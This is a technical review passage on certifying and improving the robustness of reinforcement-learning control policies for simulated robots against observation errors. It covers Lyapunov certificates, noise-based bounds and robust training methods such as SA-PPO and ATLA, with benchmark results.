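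When Yang and colleagues assumed a perfect model, the floors rose but the pattern hardly changed, except that Walker2d's floors stayed reasonable over more steps. For the other robots, the main obstacle therefore seems to be the looseness that accumulates in the bounds.

### Stability without a time limit

Verification with a Lyapunov function doesn't require following the robot step by step. The function assigns each state a number V that is zero at a target state and positive everywhere else. If the robot can't leave a region, and V falls at every step from every state in that region except the target, the robot must approach the target.

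In the one-input example, V can be the size of the lean, which falls at every step from any lean up to almost 1. Two robots leaning 0.50 and 0.51 move to about 0.450 and 0.461. The gap between them grows even though both are returning to upright. A stability proof can therefore succeed even where nearby trajectories temporarily separate.

It is difficult to find a function that falls at every single step for a trained policy. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, require only that a weighted average of V over the next M steps is lower than its current value:

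(1/M) Σ σᵢ V(xᵢ) < V(x), summed over i = 1 to M

Here x is the current state, xᵢ is the state i steps later, and the weights σᵢ average at least 1. V can rise temporarily, as it might while a robot recovers its balance.

The one-variable system x′ = 2x + u, where u is the control input, illustrates the benefit. The best controller for discounted costs stabilises this system whenever the discount factor γ is above 1/3. An earlier method could prove this only for γ above 0.809. Averaging over two steps lowered the limit to 0.623, and longer averages brought it closer to 1/3.

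For trained policies, Long and colleagues start with the policy's estimate of future reward and train a neural network to correct it until the condition holds. They report certifying policies from Gymnasium and the Control Suite. The theory assumes a resting state at which the policy applies no action, an assumption that suits balancing but not walking. A walking robot repeats a cycle, so a proof would need to measure its distance from the whole cycle or compare the same moment in successive strides.

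The theory also assumes accurate observations. With persistent sensor errors, one can usually prove only that the robot stays near the target. In the one-input example, errors of up to 0.01 could keep the robot leaning by as much as 0.011 indefinitely.

### Guarantees from added noise

Another approach adds Gaussian noise to every observation and proves a lower bound on the noisier policy's performance, without bounding the policy's slope. A small offset error in the observations barely changes the distribution of the noisy observations, so it can't greatly change the distribution of episodes, however steep the policy is.

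Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, review earlier work by Kumar and colleagues, who showed that the worst adversary can spend its whole error budget at the first step. If the noisy policy succeeds with probability p, this leads to the guarantee

success probability under attack ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

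where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ is the standard deviation of the added noise and ε is the size of all the false offsets in the episode combined. If p is 95 per cent and ε is half of σ, the guaranteed success rate is 87 per cent.

Because ε covers the whole episode, the guarantee is weak against persistent errors. An offset of 0.01 in each of Hopper's 11 readings over 1000 steps has a combined size of 0.01 × √11,000 ≈ 1.05. With σ = 0.1, that is more than ten times σ, and the guaranteed success rate is practically zero. A larger σ would help only if the policy could still perform the task under that much noise, and a policy that is sensitive to random noise has a low p even before any attack.

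Li and colleagues extend these floors to a score that penalises unpredictable returns:

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)] ≈ mean of R + (β/2) × variance of R

R is the return, and β is negative for a risk-averse agent. In tests on Gym environments and a machine-replacement problem, training policies to avoid risk generally raised the certified lower bounds, especially for large error budgets, but too much risk aversion lowered them again.

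### Contact and the size of the robot

The methods reached these sizes:

| Method | Result | Tested systems | Length of guarantee | Observation errors included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | Limit on failure probability | Ball, two cars, pendulum | 6 to 20 steps | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Properties of all reachable boxes | Pendulum and mountain car (complete) | Unlimited | No |
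| Tian and colleagues | Range of reachable states | Up to 12 state variables | 15 steps on the largest | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Return floor | Four MuJoCo robots, up to Ant | Poor at 10 steps on Ant | Yes, at every step |
| Long and colleagues | Stability around a target | Gymnasium and Control Suite tasks | Unlimited | No |
| Li and colleagues | Floor on a risk-averse score | Gym tasks, machine replacement | Whole episode | Yes, with a total budget |

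Ant appears to be the largest MuJoCo robot with a certified return over several steps. In 2023, Yang and colleagues believed their tasks had the highest dimensionality in certified reinforcement learning, though later work may have certified higher-dimensional ones. The guarantee is only probabilistic because it relies on a learned model.

The number of variables can't be the whole difficulty, because Hopper has 12 state variables if we include its position along the track, the same number as the quadrotor. But the quadrotor's motion follows known, smooth equations, while Hopper repeatedly hits the ground. If a box of states includes some with the foot just above the floor and others with the foot touching it, a proof has to cover both cases. Five such landings can produce 2⁵ = 32 cases. Merging them keeps the calculation small but loses precision, as merging rectangles did in the bouncing-ball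 test.

Proofs are possible for tasks with contact, such as the bouncing ball. However, that task has two state variables and a simple rule under which the ball loses 10 per cent of its energy at each bounce. Passing a box of states through MuJoCo's contact solver is much harder. CAROL avoids this by using a learned model, but the model may be least accurate at landings, where the forces change abruptly.

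### What testing can establish

Repeated simulation can give a reliable upper limit on the failure rate even when trajectories diverge, because each episode counts as one independent trial, however chaotic the motion. If a robot completes n episodes without falling, we can be 95 per cent confident that its probability of falling is below about 3/n. With 300 successful episodes, the limit is about 1 per cent.

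This limit applies only to the starting states and noise that the test sampled. Because nearby trajectories diverge, a successful run doesn't show that runs from neighbouring states will also succeed. At the exponent of 0.161 per step that Young and Pugeault measured for Walker Walk, two starts would have to be within about 10⁻⁷¹ of each other to remain within 0.1 after 1000 steps. Ordinary floating-point numbers can't represent such a small difference between two joint angles, so no grid of test runs could cover all the states in between.

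Random tests also can't replace a proof that a policy withstands the worst sensor errors, as the attacks on the Humanoid policy showed. More random episodes would measure a policy's average performance more accurately, but would be unlikely to include a sequence of errors as harmful as the ones in those attacks.

Some proofs also depend on sampling. Yang and colleagues average CAROL's floors over 25 starting states. For 95 per cent confidence, the inequality in their theorem requires lowering that average by about 0.9 standard deviations of the individual floors, in addition to the correction for the learned model. Using 2,500 starting states would cut this reduction to about 0.09 standard deviations but would not tighten the individual floors.

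## Can training reduce the sensitivity, and at what cost?

Training can make a policy far less sensitive to observation errors, but the loss in noise-free return ranges from none to half. On Humanoid, a penalty on changes in the action raised the return both without noise and under attack, but on HalfCheetah it halved the noise-free return. There is much less evidence that the resulting policies are easier to abstract, distil or verify.

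### Training with noisy observations

The most direct remedy is to add errors to the observations during training, so that overreacting to them costs reward. The one-input controller from the section on measurement shows what this should do. For small leans, a controller with slope k and a reading error δ gives

s′ = (1.1 − 0.1k) s − 0.1k δ

Without errors, every slope between 1 and 21 brings the robot upright. With independent errors of standard deviation σ at every step, the lean settles at a typical size of

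σ × 0.1k / √(1 − (1.1 − 0.1k)²)

| Slope k | Typical lean caused by noise | Share of a push left after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.60σ | 82% |
| 1.9 | 0.46σ | 39% |
| 8 | 0.84σ | almost none |
| 15 | 1.64σ | almost none |

A slope of about 1.9 minimizes the lean that noise causes, nearly halving it compared with the original slope of 8, but the robot then takes about seven steps to correct half of a push. With a slope of 1.2, the robot leans more from noise and corrects pushes more slowly.

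Adding random noise during training can help, but it may also make policies perform worse. Gillen and Byl's noise-trained hoppers visited fewer boxes than ordinary ones. In Malili's robot-arm tests, policies trained with more noise reacted less to the object's position and succeeded less often.

Training on observation errors chosen to do harm has had mixed results. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO policies on observations altered by an attack that used PPO's own estimate of future reward. The policies hardly learned to move. On Hopper, they scored 174 without noise when the attack ran in half of the training steps, and 6 when it ran in all of them. This collapse is avoidable, since a policy trained with an earlier method of this kind scored 2755 on Hopper in 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues. But training against a weak attack gave that policy little protection against stronger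 ones. The strongest attack cut its score to 291, below the 636 of an ordinary policy under attack.

### Penalising changes in the action

SA-PPO, the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2020, leaves the training observations accurate and penalises the policy for how much it could react to false ones. For each visited state s, the penalty is

½ max (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s)), over all ŝ in the box B(s)

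where μ is the mean action and Σ is the covariance of the policy's random actions. Training adds up these penalties, multiplies the total by a weight κ, and subtracts it from the usual objective. For a linear policy with one torque, the largest change is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so the penalty shrinks that sum.

The maximum is hard to compute for a neural network, so the researchers tried both approximations from the section on measurement. They searched the box, which may miss the worst error, and used convex relaxation to compute an upper bound, which may overestimate it. The table gives the return without noise, then under the strongest attack.

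| Task | Ordinary PPO, no noise | SA-PPO with search | SA-PPO with upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3168 | 3523 → 1403 | 3704 → 1224 |
| Walker2d | 4620 | 4912 → 2468 | 4487 → 2076 |
| Humanoid | 5271 | 6624 → 6074 | 6401 → 4690 |

On Humanoid, the attack that removed 83 per cent of the ordinary policy's return removed only 8 per cent of the better SA-PPO policy's return. On Hopper, the better SA-PPO policy still lost more than half of its return. Policies trained with the search did better under attack on all three tasks than those trained with the upper bound, possibly because the upper bound penalised changes in action that no permitted observation error could cause.

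A version for deterministic policies penalises the largest distance between π(ŝ) and π(s). On Walker2d, penalising an upper bound on this distance raised DDPG's noise-free return from 1870 to 4540 and its return under attack from 790 to 1986. On Reacher, it raised the return under attack from −27.9 to −12.4 but lowered the noise-free return from −4.4 to −5.2.

### Smoothness penalties and Lipschitz limits

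A Jacobian penalty adds a multiple of ‖J‖²_F, the sum of the squared slopes, to the training loss at each visited state. For small random errors, ‖J‖²_F is proportional to the average squared change in the action, so the penalty targets the same sensitivity as noise training without sampling noise. However, it can miss an abrupt change near a visited state. If a policy switches abruptly from one torque limit to the other, its slope just beside the switch is zero, and so is the Jacobian penalty. SA-PPO's penalty would be large there, as long as the switch lies inside the box of perturbations it covers.

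Another approach penalises the change in torque between successive steps. This produces smoother motion but constrains sensitivity less directly, because a slow-moving robot's torque can change little between steps even when the policy is steep.

A Lipschitz-limited network has a built-in cap on its slope. If each of three layers can stretch the difference between two observations by at most a factor of 2, and the nonlinear units between them never stretch it, the whole network can stretch it by at most a factor of 8. The cap holds for every observation, including ones that never came up in training. It also applies where the robot needs a strong reaction, so with a cap below 1, the one-input controller could not keep its robot upright.

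The penalised HalfCheetah policy that Chen and colleagues tested had a noise-free discounted return 17 per cent below that of ordinary PPO, but its return barely fell under attack.

### Training against a learned adversary

A smoother network does not solve the whole problem, because false observations can mislead even an exact table of actions, as the grid example showed. Zhang and colleagues therefore developed ATLA, short for alternating training with learned adversaries:

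1. Hold the adversary fixed and train the robot's policy on the false observations it produces.
2. Hold the policy fixed and train the adversary to lower the robot's reward.
3. Return to step 1, so that each trains against the latest version of the other.

They also gave some policies an LSTM memory and combined ATLA with a penalty like SA-PPO's. For each method and task they trained 21 policies and reported the one with median robustness. Each cell gives the return without noise, followed by the return under the strongest attack.

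| Task | SA-PPO | ATLA with memory | ATLA with memory and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3705 → 1076 | 3487 → 1224 | 3291 → 1772 |
| Walker2d | 4487 → 2908 | 3920 → 3219 | 3842 → 3239 |
| Ant | 4292 → 2511 | 5612 → 716 | 5359 → 3765 |
| HalfCheetah | 3632 → 3028 | 5766 → 2485 | 6157 → 4806 |

Combining the adversary with the penalty gave the highest return under attack on every task. On Ant, the adversary alone left the policy fragile, and adding the penalty raised its return under attack from 716 to 3765. On Walker2d, the penalty added almost nothing. On HalfCheetah, the combined method's policy scored far higher than SA-PPO's both with and without an attack, so the robot alone does not determine how much return is lost in exchange for robustness.

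### Setting a tolerance instead of a penalty weight

The weight κ decides how much return a policy gives up for robustness, and researchers normally find it by trial and error. Andam and colleagues instead set the largest loss they will accept, as a share η of the ordinary return:

return − worst-case return ≤ η × |return|

A multiplier λ replaces the fixed weight. It rises when the estimated loss exceeds the tolerance and falls otherwise.

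Andam and colleagues' framework covers three existing penalties, those of SA-PPO, Radial and WocaR-RL. Radial evaluates the training loss with the worst actions that false observations could cause, and WocaR-RL favours actions whose worst-case future return is high. Andam and colleagues prove bounds on the lost return in which the Radial and WocaR-RL terms each appear alongside SA-PPO's penalty, which helps explain why combining the penalties works better. On Walker2d, adding SA-PPO's penalty to WocaR-RL raised the worst return from 185 to 4444 but lowered the noise-free return from 6403 to 4800.

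They tested each method on each task against 2,328 learned attackers with different settings, which took about 1,382 processor-hours. In the table, "SA penalty" means SA-PPO's penalty with a fixed weight, and the other two columns use the tolerance. Each cell gives the noise-free return, then the lowest average return under any of three families of attack.

| Task | SA penalty | SA with tolerance | Radial with tolerance |
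|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4903 → 3796 | 4983 → 4802 | 5903 → 3728 |
| Hopper | 3555 → 1129 | 2276 → 1074 | 2617 → 1487 |
| Walker2d | 6129 → 401 | 5763 → 3866 | 5585 → 4644 |

Adding the tolerance to SA-PPO's penalty greatly improved robustness on Walker2d and reduced noise-free return by 6 per cent. On Hopper, the same change reduced noise-free return by 36 per cent and did not improve robustness.

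For these figures, Andam and colleagues chose policies with high noise-free returns, discarded those that did poorly against 40 attackers, and reported the most robust of the rest. The fixed penalty's return of 401 on Walker2d is therefore not typical of SA-PPO. The median SA-PPO policy in the 2021 tests kept a return of 2908 within the same error limit, although it faced fewer attackers.

Losses can also exceed the tolerance. The Walker2d policy in the middle column trained with a tolerance of 10 per cent but lost 33 per cent, and the Hopper policy trained with 20 per cent but lost 53 per cent. The constraint applies to discounted return, while the table gives totals for whole episodes, so a policy can meet the constraint and still show a larger loss in the table. Training also omits a term for the change between successive policies, so even in theory a policy can violate the constraint.

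The bound is too loose to measure the loss accurately. At γ = 0.99, the bound for SA-PPO's penalty could confirm a 20 per cent tolerance only if the average total variation distance were no more than about 0.001. In practice, the tolerance, η, is another setting to tune. A tolerance of 20 per cent gave the most consistent results, and a stricter one sometimes did worse. For Radial on HalfCheetah, the return under the robust Sarsa attack was 4680 at 20 per cent but only 888 at 10 per cent.

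### Keeping predicted trajectories together

Action penalties ignore what the body does with a change in torque. In 2024, Young and Pugeault instead penalised the spread of future motion, using the model of the environment that Dreamer V3 already learns:

1. From the current state, the model predicts three possible futures, each 15 steps long. They differ because the model and the policy both include randomness.
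2. At each step, the algorithm computes the variance across the three predicted states, S, and across the model's three internal summaries, H.
3. It adds these variances to the policy's loss.

penalty = Σ [Var(Sₜ) + Var(Hₜ)], summed over t = 1 to 15

A policy can lower this penalty by making the diverging futures converge again. It may also be able to lower it by acting less randomly, so the penalty does not measure divergence alone.

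| Task | Return | Exponent per step |
|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 870 → 881 | 0.033 → −0.028 |
| Cartpole Balance | 979 → 971 | 0.025 → 0.023 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 781 → 866 | 0.015 → 0.024 |
| Walker Stand | 973 → 962 | 0.169 → 0.065 |
| Walker Walk | 949 → 951 | 0.161 → 0.141 |
| Walker Run | 646 → 698 | 0.135 → 0.111 |
| Cheetah Run | 738 → 675 | 0.034 → 0.028 |

The largest loss of return was 8 per cent, on Cheetah Run. On Walker Stand, the time for a gap of 0.0001 to reach 1 rose from 55 steps to about 141. On Walker Walk it rose only from 57 to 66, so the motion remained chaotic.

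The penalty improved returns under noise on four of six tasks, but not on Walker Stand, where the exponent fell most. On Cartpole Swingup, returns under noise improved although the exponent rose, but the policy's noise-free return was also higher, which may explain part of the gain. A lower exponent is therefore a poor predictor of return under noise, though it can still mean steadier motion. On Walker Stand with noise of σ = 0.5, the penalised policy's trajectories stayed closer together than the unpenalised policy's, even though their returns were similar.

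### Returning to one reference trajectory

GIFT, which Young and Pugeault introduced in 2026, starts with a finished policy. It runs the policy from 128 starting states for 1000 steps each and keeps the highest-scoring sequence of observations as a reference. It then continues training with a new reward:

reward = 1 / (1 + (17/3) d²)

Here d is the distance between the robot's next observation and its target. To choose the target, the algorithm finds the reference observation nearest to the current one and takes the observation that follows it. The reward is 1 when d is 0 and falls to one-half when d is about 0.42. The algorithm no longer uses the original task reward.

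For SAC policies, the improvement was large:

| Task | Return | Exponent per step |
|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 976 → 974 | 0.066 → 0.005 |
| Walker Run | 759 → 735 | 0.084 → 0.011 |
| Humanoid Stand | 937 → 962 | 0.065 → 0.006 |
| Humanoid Walk | 920 → 940 | 0.192 → 0.003 |
| Humanoid Run | 282 → 346 | 0.206 → 0.004 |

At the new rate on Humanoid Walk, a gap of 0.0001 would take about 2,700 steps to grow to 1, which is longer than the episode. Young and Pugeault attribute the higher returns on Humanoid to fewer falls.

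The paper describes a roughly tenfold reduction in the exponent for both SAC and PPO, but its largest reduction for PPO was about threefold. On Walker Walk, PPO's exponent rose from 0.046 to 0.053 and its return fell from 961 to 904. On Humanoid Stand, the return of an already poor PPO policy fell from 84 to 13. The method is limited in such cases because even the best trajectory of a failing policy is a poor example to follow.

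Young and Pugeault also warn that the robot may not converge if it starts far from the reference, or if the reference passes through states that the motors can barely influence. The main experiments measured returns and exponents without adding observation noise, and the earlier penalty had mixed results, so it is uncertain whether GIFT helps against faulty sensors.

### Rewarding predictable behaviour

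The third group of remedies rewards simplicity in the whole sequence of states and actions. Gillen and Byl's reward for a low mesh dimension belongs here, as does *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which builds on SAC. Total correlation measures how much shorter a description becomes when it covers a sequence as a whole instead of each item separately:

C(x₁; …; xₙ) = E log [ p(x₁, …, xₙ) / (p(x₁) × … × p(xₙ)) ]

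Suppose a torque alternates between two values for ten steps, and either value is equally likely to come first. Encoding the ten torques separately takes one bit each, or ten bits in total, but encoding them together takes only one bit because the first torque determines the rest. The total correlation is the difference, nine bits.

The exact quantity is too hard to compute for a robot, so the method trains two networks to predict the next internal state z′ and the current action a from the preceding history. It then adds a bonus to the reward at each step:

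α log [ q(z′ | history) q(a | history) / ( f(z′ | s′) π(a | s) ) ]

The q terms are the predictions, and f and π are the probabilities that the policy's encoder and action rule assign given the actual state. The bonus is highest when the history predicts what happens almost as well as the state does. This favours regular gaits but still lets the policy react when reacting earns enough reward.

The method did not reduce noise-free return overall. Across 20 seeds, it scored higher than SAC on seven of eight Control Suite tasks and almost the same on the eighth, Walker Stand (983 against 985). The largest gain was on Hopper Stand, from 683 to 933. The researchers tuned the strength of the bonus for groups of tasks, which may have contributed to these results.

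Simplicity was measured by rounding every state and action value to one decimal place and compressing the recorded episodes with bzip2, a standard file compressor. The new policies produced the smallest files on average. Their actions were also easier to predict. On Finger Spin, a model given only the current action predicted the action three steps later with an error of 0.22, compared with 0.78 for SAC. Ten steps ahead, the errors were 0.67 and 1.57.

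With Gaussian observation noise from σ = 0.02 to 0.1, the new method also had the best average score over the eight tasks, with each task's score divided by the best method's score. Part of this lead was present without noise, since the same calculation on the noise-free returns gives about 1.00 for the new method and 0.90 for SAC.

Walker Stand provides a cleaner test because the two methods score almost equally there without noise. The new method did better under observation noise. With a stronger bonus, the policy's noise-free performance held up and its behaviour became simpler, as shown by smaller compressed files. The policy also became more tolerant of observation noise, torque noise and changes in body mass.

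The link does not always hold. On Cheetah Run, the method was about as tolerant of observation noise as SAC, and Gillen and Byl's reward lowered the mesh dimension on Hopper without reducing failures under observation noise. It is also unclear which part of the bonus helps. The researchers credit both predictions, but they set the action term's weight to one-millionth in these tasks.

### When robustness is worth its price

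An attack-resistant policy can be the worse choice for ordinary sensor noise. The 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues compared PPO and SA-PPO under random errors as well as chosen ones:

| Task | PPO, no noise | SA-PPO, no noise | PPO, random noise | SA-PPO, random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 3705 | 2101 | 2710 |
| Walker2d | 4472 | 4487 | 3007 | 4867 |
| Ant | 5687 | 4292 | 5261 | 4986 |
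| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 3632 | 5486 | 3619 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, the penalty did not reduce returns without noise, and it improved returns under random noise. On Ant and HalfCheetah, ordinary PPO still scored higher under random noise, so protection reduced returns more than the noise did. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO would have a higher average return than ordinary PPO only if the strongest attack occurred in more than about half of all episodes. For the combination of ATLA, memory and the penalty, the threshold is about 15 per cent.

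Robust training raised the noise-free return most clearly on Humanoid, from 5271 to 6624 in the 2020 tests. Fewer falls explain only part of the gain. The ordinary policy scored 5648 under random noise, with so little variation between episodes that it can rarely have fallen. Most of the nearly 1,000 points between that score and 6624 must come from a better gait. The comparison isn't entirely even, because Zhang and colleagues chose the robust method's penalty weight from six values but kept PPO's published settings for everything else. They suggest that a robust objective can help training when the observation has many dimensions.

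Too strong a penalty hurts performance. In the 2021 tests, SA-PPO's noise-free return on Hopper fell to 1436 at the largest weight, κ = 1. Standing still would earn about 1000, so this policy either barely moved forward or fell early. SA-PPO didn't match the best ATLA policy under attack at any weight. This may be because, as with the one-input controller, reducing the slope below a certain point lets the lean grow more before the controller corrects it, so noise disturbs the robot more.

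Hopper was the hardest task to protect in these experiments. No method in the tables above kept a return above 1772 on Hopper under the strongest attack, whereas the best policies kept more than 4600 on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. A one-legged robot may be less able to stay upright while reacting gently, though none of the studies isolates that cause.

### Are protected policies easier to abstract, distil or verify?

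The evidence that training helps is strongest for abstraction. Gillen and Byl's noise training and modified reward both reduced the number of boxes that a pushed hopper visited. The smaller files in the compression test from *Maximum Total Correlation Reinforcement Learning* suggest a similar effect, since rounding to one decimal place puts each value into an interval 0.1 wide. But file size also depends on the order in which the robot visits its boxes, so a smaller file need not mean fewer boxes. The policies in both experiments acted on exact observations, so neither experiment shows that a policy can control a robot from the boxes alone.

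GIFT could also help. A robot that always returns to one recorded path should need few boxes, at most about one per recorded step if the boxes are wide enough to contain its deviations. Young and Pugeault did not count the boxes.

The closest result on distillation is the lower action-prediction error on Finger Spin. However, the model that predicts those actions a few steps ahead does not control the robot, so its errors never affect the robot's behavior. The studies of SA-PPO, ATLA, GIFT and total correlation did not test whether a tree or formula could copy their protected policies better than ordinary ones.

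Verification has improved mainly where training targeted the proof itself, as it did in CAROL. Atari experiments by Zhang and colleagues show that an agent can resist attacks and still be hard to verify. In Pong, attacks cut an ordinary agent's score from 21 to −21, the lowest possible. An agent trained with a search for harmful errors kept its perfect 21, but the verifier could not prove that even one of its actions would stay the same. SA-PPO's other solver, convex relaxation, minimises an upper bound of the kind a verifier computes, and the same calculation can certify a limit on how far a robot's action will change. That limit covers only the action, so proving that the robot stays upright would still require a bound on its motion.
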